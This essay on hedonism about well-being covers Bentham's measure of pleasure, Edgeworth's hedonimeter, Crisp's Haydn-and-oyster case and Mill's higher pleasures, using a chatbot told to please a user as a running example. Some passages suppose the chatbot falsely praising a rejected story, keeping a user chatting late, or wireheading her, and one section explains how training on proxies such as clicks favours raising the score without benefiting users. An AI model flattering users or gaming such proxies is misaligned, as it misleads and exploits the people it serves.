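# Hedonism about well-being and AI systems that maximize pleasure

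## What hedonism about well-being claims

Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure is in itself good for a person, and only pain is in itself bad for them. On this view, a life goes well to the extent that the pleasure in it outweighs the pain. Thinkers in India and Greece defended versions of it more than two thousand years ago, and Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer, based a theory of law and morals on it in the eighteenth century. Few philosophers accept it now, but nearly every treatment of well-being still discusses it. It bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because pleasure looks like a goal one could give a machine.

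Hedonism about well-being claims that how well a person's life goes depends only on pleasure and pain. Suppose a company instructs a chatbot to make its user feel good, and one evening the user writes that a magazine has rejected her short story. The chatbot could tell her that the story is brilliant and the editors are fools. It could go through the draft with her, which would hurt that evening but might please her a good deal by spring. It could make her laugh about something else, suggest that she call a friend, or keep her chatting until two in the morning because she seems to like it. With the right equipment, it could run a current through the reward system of her brain, which is called wireheading. All of these fit the instruction, but a hedonist has to judge which are good for her by pleasure and pain alone, and may have to accept the awkward conclusion that wireheading is best.

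"Well-being" means how good a life is for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting. Giving to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the help, but that leaves open whether it is good for the giver. Well-being can also be negative, as it is for someone in unending agony. We can ask about a person's well-being over an afternoon or over a whole life, and the answers may differ. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, holds that the whole life is what counts and that single moments matter only through what they add to it.

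Some things are good only as a means. *Hedonism* (Heathwood, 2013) gives the example of medicine, which is worth taking only for the health it brings. If some things are good for what they lead to, others must be good in themselves, and the hedonist's claim is about those. According to hedonists, money, health, friendship and a published story can all be good for a person as causes of pleasure or protections against pain.

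According to Bramble's definition, which is the most exact, any two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains during their lives must also be alike in every respect in which those lives went well or badly for them. So a true friend and a convincing fake contribute equally to a person's well-being if the person's life would feel the same throughout with either. Heathwood points out that the view combines two claims, that every pleasure is good in itself and that nothing else is, and critics attack both. Against the first, they cite cruel pleasures, such as the enjoyment the serial killer Ted Bundy took in what he did to his victims. The hedonist about well-being can answer that this enjoyment was good for Bundy, and that the case is so offensive partly because he gained from a monstrous act. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but it shows how little moral approval the word "good"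 implies here.

A full hedonist also holds that pleasure is good because it is pleasant. Someone could agree that pleasure is the only good but give another reason, for instance that it fulfils human nature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count that person as a hedonist about the explanation. If pleasure is good only because it is pleasant, pleasure from an electrode counts for as much as equal pleasure from a friend. If it is good because it fulfils human nature, one could argue that pleasure from an electrode does not do so.

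### What the view leaves open

In ordinary speech, a hedonist is someone who pursues sex, drugs and rich food without thinking about the future. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* calls this "Folk Hedonism" and distinguishes it from the philosophers' view, which counts future pain as fully as present pleasure. Hedonism about well-being also doesn't advise people to aim at pleasure. As hedonists have long said, many people enjoy themselves most when they are absorbed in something else.

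Psychological hedonism is the claim that people want only their own pleasure for its own sake, and want everything else as a means to it. Apparent counterexamples include a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades and a parent who wants a child to flourish after the parent's death. A defender can always propose a hidden motive, such as the soldier's brief satisfaction at acting heroically, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* rightly replies that being able to tell such a story is no reason to believe it. Epicurus, Bentham and John Stuart Mill all used psychological hedonism to support their view of the good. Heathwood argues that this support fails even if psychological hedonism is true. The step from "people want only pleasure" to "only pleasure is good for them" requires the premise that only what a person wants for its own sake is good for her,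 which is a rival theory of well-being.

Hedonism about well-being also doesn't imply any view about what people ought to do. One can accept it and still reject hedonistic utilitarianism, which adds that people ought to bring about the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, counting everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that no theory of well-being has direct moral implications by itself, and that a person with a very demanding idea of the good life may still oppose all interference with how others live. A hedonist who builds AI assistants could therefore consistently refuse to wire up anyone's brain for pleasure without consent. But if the wire really gave the user more pleasure over their whole life, she could not object that it would be worse for them, and would have to appeal to the ethics of consent instead.

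Hedonists use the word "pleasure" very widely, which lets their view account for more of what seems good in a life. Heathwood's list includes eating chocolate, getting high, falling in love, solving a problem, being proud and reading a novel. Relief, gratitude, tranquillity and delight in another's misfortune also count as pleasures, while boredom, shame and grief count as pains. Critics who say that there is more to life than pleasure often mean only bodily pleasure, and a hedonist can agree with them. The wide use raises the question of what all these pleasures have in common, which philosophers have debated since Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century.

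### The arguments for it

Almost everyone agrees that pleasure makes a life better. Hedonists make the more disputed claim that only pleasure does so in itself, so an argument for hedonism has to show that nothing else is good for a person in itself. The main rivals to hedonism are desire theories and objective list theories. According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, whether or not she ever learns of it. According to objective list theories, several things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person in themselves, and may be so even if she takes no pleasure in them.

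Heathwood argues against objective list theories by asking the reader to imagine a person who has friends, knowledge and achievements but enjoys none of them. Once we picture her vividly, unmoved by all of it, it becomes hard to insist that these things do her any good. The argument relies on the principle, which Heathwood traces to the philosopher Peter Railton, that whatever benefits a person must engage or resonate with her in some way.

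If this works, I think it shows only that a good does not benefit a person who is indifferent to it. That is compatible with the hybrid view that friendship benefits people when they enjoy it, and that the friendship is then part of the benefit along with the enjoyment. The principle can even count against hedonism. If pleasure is just one kind of feeling, a person might have it and be indifferent to it. Pleasure would then not benefit her, just as knowledge she doesn't care about would not. Heathwood's reply is that a person's liking a pleasure is part of what makes it a pleasure.

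Bramble instead bases the case on the experience requirement, the claim that something can benefit or harm a being only if it changes what its experience is like. This does count against the hybrid view. Suppose a woman enjoys being famous, and her fame then collapses without her ever finding out. The hybrid view implies that she has lost something of value to her, but the experience requirement rules this out because her experience hasn't changed.

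Many people reject the claim that things can benefit us only through our experience, usually because of the philosopher Shelly Kagan's example of the deceived businessman. He dies content, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but his wife has been unfaithful, his children despise him and his partner has robbed the firm. Kagan finds it hard to believe that this life went about as well as a life could go. Bramble offers those who share that reaction an argument from death. If fame or success could benefit a person without affecting her experience, it could also benefit her after she died, since her being alive would contribute nothing to the benefit. But Bramble thinks nothing benefits the dead. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson won enormous posthumous fame, which they would dearly have wanted, and we still think of their lives as unfortunate. Bramble concludes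 that nothing benefits anyone except through experience.

The weak point is the step about Van Gogh. Bramble admits that posthumous benefits might exist and be slight, and says only that he can think of no principled reason why they should be slight. They need not be very slight, though. Van Gogh's life was full of illness and loneliness, and it could still be a sad one even if later fame improved it by a fair amount. Even if the experience requirement holds, hedonism needs a further step, because some philosophers hold that conscious states can be valuable for reasons other than their pleasantness. Bramble takes that step for granted. If the experience requirement holds, the assistant's false praise has not harmed the rejected writer, provided she never sees through it and it never reduces her later pleasure.

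The remaining argument for hedonism explains away the intuitions that support rival theories. Hedonists say that friendship, knowledge and art please people so reliably that we come to treat them as good in themselves, as a miser treats money. The mistake may even be useful, because a person who thinks that friendship matters for its own sake probably gets more pleasure from her friends. This is a fair defence for someone who already has reasons to accept hedonism, but it is a weak reason to accept it, since a list theorist can reverse the explanation and say that we enjoy friendship because we correctly see that it is good.

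### Epicurus and Plato

Greek hedonists disagreed about which pleasures to seek. Aristippus and his followers, the Cyrenaics, recommended immediate pleasures, and bodily ones above all. Epicurus (c. 341–271 BCE) agreed that pleasure is the good but gave nearly opposite advice. In the *Letter to Menoeceus* (1926 translation), he wrote that by pleasure he meant "freedom from pain in the body and from trouble in the mind". He held that every pleasure is good, but that some aren't worth choosing because they bring greater discomfort later. He also thought that people who want little are hard to disappoint, and that bread and water give the highest pleasure to someone who needs them.

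Epicurus counted the absence of pain as a pleasure, which can seem strange because a stone is also free of pain, but he did not think of it as a mere lack of feeling. God and the Good Life's *Epicurus’ Letter to Menoeceus* (course material from the University of Notre Dame) includes a passage from an ancient account of his views in which he classes peace of mind as a pleasure of rest, and joy and delight as pleasures of activity. The Cyrenaics recognised only pleasures of activity. An Epicurean assistant would try to calm the writer, and perhaps to loosen her wish for publication, rather than thrill her. It is less clear whether it could simply sedate her. Epicurus held that a pleasant life requires sober reasoning and prudence, but he valued them for the sake of that life, so it is uncertain whether he would still have valued them if a drug could produce the same calm more easily. He also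 stated an early form of the experience requirement, arguing that all good and evil consists in sensation and that death is nothing to us because it is the end of sensation.

The classic attack on a life of pleasure alone comes from Plato's *Philebus* (1925 translation), in which Socrates asks a young man named Protarchus whether he would be content to live his whole life in the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says that he would need nothing more. Socrates then removes all thought from that life. Without memory, Protarchus could not recall having enjoyed anything. Without true opinion, he could not think that he was enjoying himself while he was, and without the power to calculate, he could not look forward to enjoying himself later. That would be the life of a mollusc or an oyster, and Protarchus is speechless. Socrates also asks about a life of complete knowledge with no pleasure or pain,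 and Protarchus does not want that either. They agree that everyone would choose a life that mixes the two, so pleasure by itself cannot be the good.

Remembering, anticipating and noticing one's pleasures are themselves pleasant, as Heathwood says, so the mixed life contains more pleasure than the oyster's, and the hedonist can prefer it too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that pleasure is a conscious experience, so whatever the oyster undergoes without being aware of it is not pleasure.

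O'Reilly, in *The Jellyfish's Pleasures*, reads the passage in a way that makes this second answer look like Plato's own point. She argues that the Greek word usually translated as "mollusc" most likely means a jellyfish, an animal that ancient writers placed barely above plants. On her reading, which draws on Plato's *Timaeus*, part of a jellyfish's body can register something, but no mind receives it, so the animal never feels pleasure. Protarchus's idea of a supremely pleasant life without any thought is therefore self-contradictory. If she is right, a machine designed to maximise pleasure would have to leave its users some capacity for thought. But her argument only gives a reason to preserve the awareness that one is enjoying something, and a person could keep that while losing most of her other abilities.

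### Why a machine needs a proxy

The assistant has no direct access to a user's pleasure. The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts. In the relevant kind of training, the model produces an output, some procedure scores it, and an algorithm shifts the numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The score, called the training signal, must be something a computer can record. A computer can't record a user's pleasure, so developers must use a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for what they care about, such as a smile on a camera, a click, a thumbs-up or the length of a conversation. Economists faced the same difficulty long ago. Pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to measure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so they turned to the preferences that people reveal in their choices. But if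 psychological hedonism is false, choices are poor evidence of pleasure, because people choose things for many other reasons. Asking people how they feel is better, but even an honest answer can be wrong. Bramble quotes the philosopher Daniel Haybron's example of a refrigerator with a whining bearing. The owner stopped noticing the noise long ago, but it still spoils his days, and when the compressor stops he notices both the silence and a headache. An hour earlier, he might sincerely have said that nothing was bothering him, so training a system on his answers would not have rewarded it for fixing the refrigerator. Training will also favour ways of raising the score that do nothing for the user's pleasure, or lower it, because the algorithm responds only to the score.

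## Bentham's measure of pleasure, from 1789

A hedonist choosing between the chatbot's options needs a way to compare a pleasant evening with a pleasant spring. Jeremy Bentham offered one in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which he printed privately in 1780 and published in 1789. In its short fourth chapter, he explains how to measure the value of a "lot" of pleasure or pain, meaning a single episode, large or small.

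For Bentham, the value of a pleasure to one person depends on four circumstances: its intensity, duration, certainty, and nearness in time (propinquity). Two more matter when someone is judging the act that produces the pleasure: fecundity, the chance that more pleasures will follow, and purity, the chance that pains will not. Bentham remarked that these two strictly belong to the act rather than the pleasure. A hangover, for example, makes drinking a worse choice without making it any less pleasant at the time. Where an act affects several people, he added a seventh circumstance, extent, which is the number of people affected.

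Certainty and nearness stop mattering once someone is feeling the pleasure, because it is then both certain and present. That leaves intensity and duration. The view that a pleasure's value depends only on these two is called quantitative hedonism, and it has some harsh consequences. In a later chapter, on motives, Bentham held that even the pleasure a malicious man takes in his enemy's pain is good while it lasts, and as good as any other pleasure that isn't more intense. The only thing that counts against this pleasure is the harm it leads to.

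### The procedure, with numbers

Bentham's procedure starts with one act and the person it affects most directly. The first two steps are to add up the pleasures, then the pains, that the act produces at once for that person. The third and fourth do the same for later pleasures and pains. The fifth is to weigh all the pleasures against all the pains to find the act's good or bad tendency for that person. The sixth is to repeat the process for everyone else affected and calculate the balance for the whole group.

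Suppose the chatbot has to decide between praising the rejected story and going through the draft with its writer. All the numbers here are invented. Intensity is measured from 0, which is neutral, duration is in hours, and an uncertain pleasure or pain counts in proportion to its probability. Bentham gives no formula, but multiplying is the obvious way to apply his list. If a magazine takes the story next spring, the writer will feel pleasure of intensity 8 for 10 hours, or 80 points. If the magazines turn it down again, she will feel pain of intensity 5 for 4 hours, or 20 points. The story has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance as it stands and a 40 per cent chance after revision. The writer also has a friend, who will feel 10 points of pleasure if the story is accepted and 10 points of pain if it is rejected.

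| Step | Praise the story | Go through the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Pleasure at once | 6 × 2 hours = 12 | 2 × 2 hours = 4 |
| 2. Pain at once | 1 × 2 hours = 2 | 5 × 2 hours = 10 |
| 3. Later pleasure | 0.1 × 80 = 8 | 0.4 × 80 = 32 |
| 4. Later pain | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 |
| 5. Balance for the writer | 12 − 2 + 8 − 18 = 0 | 4 − 10 + 32 − 12 = 14 |
| 6. Balance for the friend | 1 − 9 = −8 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
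| Total | −8 | 12 |

The chatbot should therefore go through the draft. However, the table leaves out propinquity, and including it can reverse the result. If whatever happens next spring counts for only half because it is far off, the writer's own balance is 5 for praise and 4 for honest criticism. A consistent hedonist has reason to leave propinquity out, since a pleasure in spring will not feel weaker because it was distant in the autumn. Distance can make a pleasure less certain, but the probabilities already include that.

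Bentham wrote the chapter for legislators, who aim at pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and who also use pleasure and pain as instruments, most obviously when they punish. He asked people to keep the procedure in view, but did not expect them to follow it strictly before every moral judgement, law or verdict. He thought their judgements would be more exact the more closely they followed it. The steps are mechanical enough that researchers in the 2000s wrote a program called Jeremy to carry out a version of them.

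Bentham also denied that his measure was new, using land as an example. An estate is valuable for the pleasures it brings and the pains it averts, and everyone agrees that it is worth more the longer the owner will have it, the more certain he is to get it and the sooner it comes to him. Buyers never think about the intensity of the pleasure, he said, because that depends on what each owner will do with the place. The price of land therefore reflects the factors on his list for one person that are easy to record, but not how much anyone will enjoy it.

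### A unit, a zero and other people

The table treats intensities as if they were lengths, which requires three things that Bentham's chapter does not provide. The scale needs a unit, so that a pleasure of 6 is three times as strong as a pleasure of 2. It needs a true zero, where experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. And a point must stand for the same intensity for the writer as for her friend.

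The totals depend on where zero, the neutral point, falls on the intensity scale. An hour at intensity 6 and three hours at intensity 2 both total 6. If the neutral point is really one point lower, the same feelings have intensities of 7 and 3, and the long mild pleasure has the larger total, 9 to 7. If it is one point higher, the intensities are 5 and 1, and the short strong pleasure has the larger total, 5 to 3.

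In the nineteenth century, economists took up the problem of measuring pleasure because they wanted to apply calculus to human satisfaction. The English economist William Stanley Jevons wrote in *The theory of political economy* (1871) that anyone who wants to treat pleasure and pain as magnitudes must accept what Bentham laid down. He treated pleasure as a quantity with two dimensions, intensity and time, and expected to get many of the numbers from statistics on people's behavior. But he denied that anyone could compare one person's pleasure mathematically with another's.

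Ten years later the economist Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), tried to supply the missing unit of pleasure. He chose the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and held that all such increases are equal. If someone preferred one of them to another, he argued, the preferred one would have to be more pleasurable, so it would contain at least two noticeable steps and would not be the smallest. He admitted that this falls short of a proof, and compared it to the rule in probability theory that cases count as equally likely when we see no difference between them.

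He then asked the reader to imagine "an ideally perfect instrument", the hedonimeter, which registers a person's pleasure from moment to moment. Its needle flickers with the passions, steadies during intellectual work, sinks for hours to the neighbourhood of zero, and now and then shoots up. A moving plate records the height of the needle as a curve. The person's happiness between two times is the area between the curve and the zero line, or in symbols

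H = ∫ h(t) dt,

where h(t) is the height of the needle at time t. To get the happiness of a population, one adds up the areas for everyone in it. Edgeworth considered correcting for the fact that time seems to run faster in some states than in others, but thought that people probably allow for this already when they judge how pleasant a state is.

Edgeworth argued, against Jevons, that comparing two people's pleasures is no harder in kind than comparing one person's pleasures at different times, since both depend on an axiom that nobody can prove. He held that anyone who feels one unit of pleasure for one unit of time is to "count for one". He granted that we only infer what others feel, but said that a large number of measurements can make up for their lower accuracy.

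That last answer works for random errors, which cancel out over many measurements, but not for differences between people's scales. Suppose one woman can tell fifty steps between indifference and ecstasy, and another can tell only ten. By Edgeworth's unit, the first woman's ecstasy counts as five times as great as the second's. She may feel five times as much pleasure, or she may only be better at telling her feelings apart, and more measurements won't settle which. This matters because Edgeworth concluded that people with a greater capacity for pleasure should get more of the means to it, if the aim is the greatest total. A machine that shared out resources by his rule would favour whoever appeared to feel the most.

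Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, suggests that an experience is above zero on a scale of pleasure when the person prefers having it to having no experience at all. The unit might then be a minute of experience that she prefers, with a stated strength, to no experience. He thinks something like this lies behind much modern research on happiness, in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman returned to Bentham's idea of adding up moments. Comparing people remains difficult because it now requires comparing the strength of their preferences.

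### Push-pin and poetry

The best-known statement of quantitative hedonism is "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry." Push-pin was a children's game played with pins. The sentence is John Stuart Mill's misquotation of Bentham, from his essay on Bentham, as the Classical Utilitarianism Web Site's *The Rationale of Reward* notes. Vergara (2011), in *Bentham and Mill on the "Quality" of Pleasures*, found that the philosophers G. E. Moore and Alan Ryan both repeated it as Bentham's own.

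In *The Rationale of Reward*, Bentham wrote that, prejudice aside, push-pin has the same value as music and poetry, and is worth more than either if it gives more pleasure. He says that everybody can play push-pin while only a few people relish poetry, and that push-pin is always innocent while poets deal in fictions and stir up passions and prejudices. These reasons have little to do with how a single game compares with a single poem. He was asking which pastimes a government should value, and in the language of the fourth chapter of his 1789 book, he was counting extent and purity along with intensity.

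In the rest of the passage, Bentham is kinder to the arts than its reputation suggests. He thought the arts keep people from drunkenness, slander and gambling, and gave them much of the credit for the existence of a party opposed to war. He objected instead to critics who shame people out of harmless amusements, and compared them to hosts who spoil their guests' appetite. He thought a child building houses of cards was happier than Louis XIV building Versailles.

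Vergara goes further and denies that Bentham looked only at quantity. He notes that Bentham preferred the word "value" to "quantity" because quantity does not cover such things as certainty, and that he listed quality among the features of a punishment. This is a fair correction, but preferring "value" for that reason doesn't support the idea that one kind of pleasure is worth more than an equal amount of another. In the same passage Bentham says that the value of these arts is exactly in proportion to the pleasure they yield, and calls every other claim to pre-eminence "altogether fanciful". Mill's sentence leaves out Bentham's point about the public, but it is fairly close to what Bentham thought about pleasure.

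### Haydn and the oyster

If a pleasure's value is its intensity multiplied by its duration, a faint pleasure that lasts long enough will outweigh any strong one. Crisp objected to this with a story in which an angel offers a soul in heaven a choice between two lives on Earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who was successful, cheerful and popular, and died at seventy-seven. The other is the life of an oyster that feels only a mild sensual pleasure, like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes, so that its total pleasure could exceed Haydn's.

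If Haydn's life averages 10 points of pleasure a year and the oyster's averages a hundredth of a point, Haydn's total is 77 × 10 = 770, and the oyster passes it after 77,000 years. Different numbers would change how long this takes, but the oyster would still pass Haydn eventually as long as its average pleasure is above zero. Some hedonists say that Plato's mollusc isn't aware of any pleasure and so has none. That answer doesn't help here, because this oyster feels its pleasure.

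A hedonist can accept the result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people do. Their view has some support, because nobody can picture 77,000 years, and someone who tries will probably imagine being bored, which the oyster never is. Still, many people say they would turn down an oyster life of any length, and they may object to how little that life contains as well as to the boredom they imagine.

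Another reply is that each further year of the same faint pleasure may add slightly less value than the year before. If each year is worth 0.1% less than the last, the oyster's total can never exceed 10, so Haydn's life remains better. But the oyster feels the same in its ten-thousandth year as in its first, and this rule makes the later year worth less than a ten-thousandth as much. A view on which only the feeling counts can't explain the difference. The rule would also make the ten-thousandth year of a constant ache almost harmless.

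Crisp has a subtler argument against adding up pleasures. He imagines a woman who has enjoyed both an ice-cold lemonade and *Pride and Prejudice*, and who says that no amount of lemonade could give her as much enjoyment as the novel did. She enjoyed the novel's wit, syntax and drawing of character, and more lemonade would give her none of those. So one enjoyment can be worth more than any quantity of another, and enjoyment is still the only thing that counts toward well-being.

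This is hard to reconcile with any measure like Edgeworth's. If both pleasures consist of the same small units, and the novel contains a finite number of them, then enough lemonade will match it. Crisp's hedonist therefore has to give up the common unit, and the calculus with it. She also has to say at what point more of a lesser pleasure stops making up for the loss of a better one. One could arrange pleasures in a long series from the novel down to the lemonade, each only slightly less good than the one before. At each step, it seems that a much longer stretch of the next pleasure would make up for the small loss. If so, enough lemonade is better than the novel. She can avoid this conclusion only if some pleasure in the series is worth more than any amount of the next one, which is barely different from it.

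Kraut (2024) finds a ranking of this sort in Plato and Aristotle, who placed the experience of being a good human being in a higher order than an oyster's pleasure in nourishment. That ranking is consistent with the experience requirement, but it is not hedonist if it rests on something other than pleasantness.

In 1861, Mill gave pleasures a second dimension of value, quality. Saunders argues in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility* that quality and quantity are independent but can be traded off, as they can in wine, and that this lets Mill answer the case of the oyster. The answer works only if the rate of exchange keeps getting worse, so that each extra year of low-quality pleasure makes up for less high-quality pleasure than the last. If quality merely multiplies amount, and a year of Haydn's pleasures counts a hundred times over, the oyster needs 7.7 million years instead of 77,000, and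 the angel can supply them. A worsening rate avoids an absolute ranking of pleasures, but it brings back the problem of the ten-thousandth year.

Crisp ends with a harder version, in which the angel also offers to change what the soul wants. The soul would then desire the oyster's pleasures far more strongly than Haydn's, even after full acquaintance with both, and would keep desiring them strongly throughout its life as an oyster. Crisp measures enjoyment by strength of desire, so he concludes that the hedonist must accept that this oyster's life would be better for the soul, but need not accept that the oyster's life would be better for people as they are now. Replies that depend on the pleasure being faint fail here, since it no longer is. Appealing to a judge who knows both pleasures also fails if the angel can alter the judge, and a machine that could change what people enjoy would have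 the same power.

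## Mill's higher and lower pleasures, from 1861

Bentham had said that push-pin is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure, and critics thought hedonism a doctrine fit only for pigs. Ancient opponents of Epicurus had made the same comparison, and in 1850 the essayist Thomas Carlyle mocked utilitarian ideas as "pig philosophy". The serious objection behind the insult is that if only pleasure is good for anyone, and pigs have plenty of it, then a person who spent her life on a pig's pleasures could live as well as a poet, or better. The critics found this absurd and concluded that a good life needs some nobler end than pleasure.

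John Stuart Mill half agreed with them. He was the heir to Bentham's ideas, but Carlyle had impressed him, and reading poetry had helped him through a crisis in his early twenties (Brännmark 2007, *Pleasure, Preference, and Happiness*). In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill began with the Epicureans' answer that the accusation degrades human beings, because it assumes they can enjoy only what pigs enjoy. He added that earlier utilitarians had ranked mental pleasures above bodily ones because they last longer, cost less and are safer. He thought this argument succeeded, but it makes the advantage of poetry depend on circumstances, and it would fail if someone invented a bodily pleasure that was lasting, cheap and safe. Mill therefore claimed that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others in themselves. He wrote that it would be absurd to judge pleasures by quantity alone when we judge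 everything else by quality as well. Philosophers call this view qualitative hedonism.

### The competent-judge test

Mill judges which of two pleasures is better by the preferences of people who know both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, regardless of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it, that pleasure is the more desirable. He then describes a stronger case, in which people well acquainted with both would choose one even though it comes with more discontent, and would not give it up for "any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of". In that case, Mill holds, we may credit the preferred pleasure with so much higher quality that quantity hardly matters in comparison.

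Mill sets out his conditions on the judges at several points in the chapter. They must have experienced both pleasures, be equally capable of enjoying each, and be in the habit of observing their own minds. They must set aside the consequences and moral merits of what they are comparing. If they disagree, the majority's verdict is final. Mill accepted this method because he thought we have no other way to find out even which of two pains is sharper.

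Suppose we ask twenty people to compare the pleasure of working out the ending of a short story they are writing with the pleasure of watching comic videos. Five have never written a story and three can't enjoy the videos, so they can't judge. The remaining twelve must ignore whether writing is a worthier hobby and whether the story might sell. Mill doesn't tell us to make the two pleasures equal in amount, but we have to, since a preference for the larger pleasure wouldn't be evidence of its quality. The judges say the pleasure of the videos is twice as intense, so we offer them one hour of videos or two hours of writing. Eleven of the twelve, almost all of them, choose the writing, so by Mill's test its pleasure is higher in quality.

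We can then increase the hours of videos. At five hours most of the judges still choose the two hours of writing, but at ten hours eight of them choose the videos. For these judges, the pleasure of writing is worth between five and ten times an equal amount of the pleasure of the videos. If no quantity of videos had changed their minds, we would have Mill's stronger case. According to course notes from Pomona College, on the weaker claim a higher pleasure could be worth ten times as much as a lower one, or 1.4 times as much. Raising the quantity until the judges switch would give us a figure. Mill does not describe that step, though he calls the judges' preference the rule for measuring quality against quantity.

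The majority rule can fail to rank three pleasures. For example, a third of the judges might prefer poetry to music and music to chess, a third might prefer music to chess and chess to poetry, and the rest might prefer chess to poetry and poetry to music. Two-thirds then prefer poetry to music, two-thirds music to chess, and two-thirds chess to poetry, so the votes give no ranking. This can happen only when experienced people differ a good deal, and Mill expected them to agree on his main question.

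Mill thought it unquestionable that competent judges prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, by which he meant intellect, feeling, imagination and moral sentiment. He claimed that few people would agree to become an animal in return for all an animal's pleasures, and that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if she believed the fool was more satisfied. He attributed this mainly to a sense of dignity. He also denied that the person who refuses gives up happiness, because he distinguished happiness from contentment, which comes most easily to those with few capacities. He concluded that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that a fool who disagrees does so because he knows only his own side of the question.

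Mill offered hardly any evidence that judges have this preference. Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill’s Qualitative Hedonism*, replies that he didn't need to. Mill's opponents already believed that poetry is better than push-pin, and he wanted to show that a hedonist could believe it too. Anyone who denies that poetry is better has no reason to abandon Bentham's view. This is a good defence of Mill against Carlyle, but it doesn't help someone who does not yet know which pleasures are better and hopes to find out from the test.

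### Does a higher pleasure always win?

Philosophers disagree about how much better Mill thought the higher pleasures were. On the strict reading, any amount of a higher pleasure is worth more than any amount of a lower one. On the trade-off reading, higher quality makes a pleasure more valuable, but enough of a lower pleasure can still outweigh it. Su (2012), in *Mill’s Distinction of Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, names Jonathan Riley as the leading defender of the strict reading and Wendy Donner as the key figure on the other side. Su also places Christoph Schmidt-Petri and Saunders on Donner's side.

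The strict reading rests mainly on Mill's remark about judges who would not give up one pleasure for any quantity of another. Schmidt-Petri answers that Mill lets us infer a vast difference in quality from such a refusal, but does not say that every difference in quality would lead to one. Similarly, if a runner wins by a whole lap, we can infer that she is much faster than the others, but a faster runner need not win by a lap.

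Saunders uses the example of a committee comparing philosophers' publications to show that quality can be traded for quantity in some comparisons but not in others. Edmund Gettier published one famous three-page paper and nothing else of note. The committee might reasonably prefer someone with many papers that were only slightly less good. But if those papers were only as good as an average second-year student's, the committee could prefer Gettier no matter how many papers the rival had.

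Mill's text favours the trade-off reading. He gives a rule for measuring quality against quantity, which would have little point if quality always won, and he says that a happy life contains "many and various pleasures". The strict reading also fits badly with how people live. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics describes someone who could spend a stimulating evening with friends but stays in with a takeaway and whatever is on television. The strict reading implies that no competent judge would ever do this, so a great many people would not count as competent judges.

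As a theory of value, the strict reading has worse consequences. Su observes that a government that followed it could never sacrifice a little higher pleasure for a few people to give many people a great deal of lower pleasure. Within a single life, if pleasures are weighed by their probability, as Bentham weighed them, the strict reading makes a one-in-a-million chance of a minute's mild enjoyment of a poem worth more than a guaranteed lifetime of good food, warmth and rest.

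When Mill's defenders give up the strict reading, they lose the simplest way to deny that a long enough oyster's life would be better than Haydn's. Su tries to keep part of that reading. In the chapter on justice, Mill writes that our claim to security seems so much stronger than ordinary claims that the difference in degree becomes a difference in kind. Su concludes that some goods outrank others absolutely, but that this gives no fixed ranking of pleasures. This is a sensible reading of Mill on justice, but it concerns what people may demand of one another and doesn't help us compare pleasures such as reading a novel and taking a very long bath.

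### The dilemma about quality

In 1882 the philosopher Alexander Bain remarked that critics had paid more attention to Mill's two or three pages on quality than to the rest of the book. Vergara, who quotes him, notes that Bain himself could see no difference of quality between pleasures. The objection that most damaged the doctrine is a dilemma that draws on T. H. Green, F. H. Bradley (whose 1876 book includes an essay called "Pleasure for Pleasure's Sake") and G. E. Moore (writing in 1903).

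Suppose an hour of poetry and an hour of push-pin are equally intense, and the hour of poetry is better for the person. If the hour of poetry is better because it is more pleasant, then it contains more pleasure after all, and "quality" is another name for quantity. If it is better for some other reason, then something besides pleasantness makes a life go better, and Mill has abandoned hedonism.

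Moore argued that if colour were the only good thing, we could have no reason to prefer red to blue unless red were somehow more of a colour. Likewise, he thought, someone who holds that pleasure is the only good can prefer one pleasure to another only because it is more of a pleasure. Fletcher (2008), in *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value*, warns against treating the critics' objections as one. He takes Green and Moore to say that Mill lets in a second good besides pleasure, and Bradley to argue that differences of quality don't fit with the aim of producing the greatest amount of pleasure. Brännmark also credits Bradley with the other half of the dilemma, that building quality into the feeling turns it back into quantity.

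Some of Mill's defenders begin by separating his claims. Martin (1972), in *A defence of Mill's qualitative hedonism*, finds in the passage the claims that mental pleasures as a kind are more valuable than bodily ones, that value does not depend on quantity alone, and that experienced judges settle the matter. West (2003), in *An Introduction to Mill’s Utilitarian Ethics*, divides the doctrine differently. According to Su, he distinguishes the claims that pleasures differ in quality, that some are superior because of their quality, and that the superior ones involve distinctively human faculties. Any of these could be false while the others were true, so a critic who finds an intellectual pleasure that nobody much values has not refuted the whole doctrine. Separating the claims does not resolve the dilemma, though, which is about how quality could make any pleasure superior.

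Building on Riley's idea that higher pleasures are infinitely superior, a defender could say that a higher pleasure contains infinitely more pleasure than a lower one. That would be hedonism, but the defender would have to accept that quality is a kind of quantity. The claim is also hard to believe about actual feelings, since a mild pleasure in a poem doesn't seem infinitely more pleasant than a hot bath after a day in the rain.

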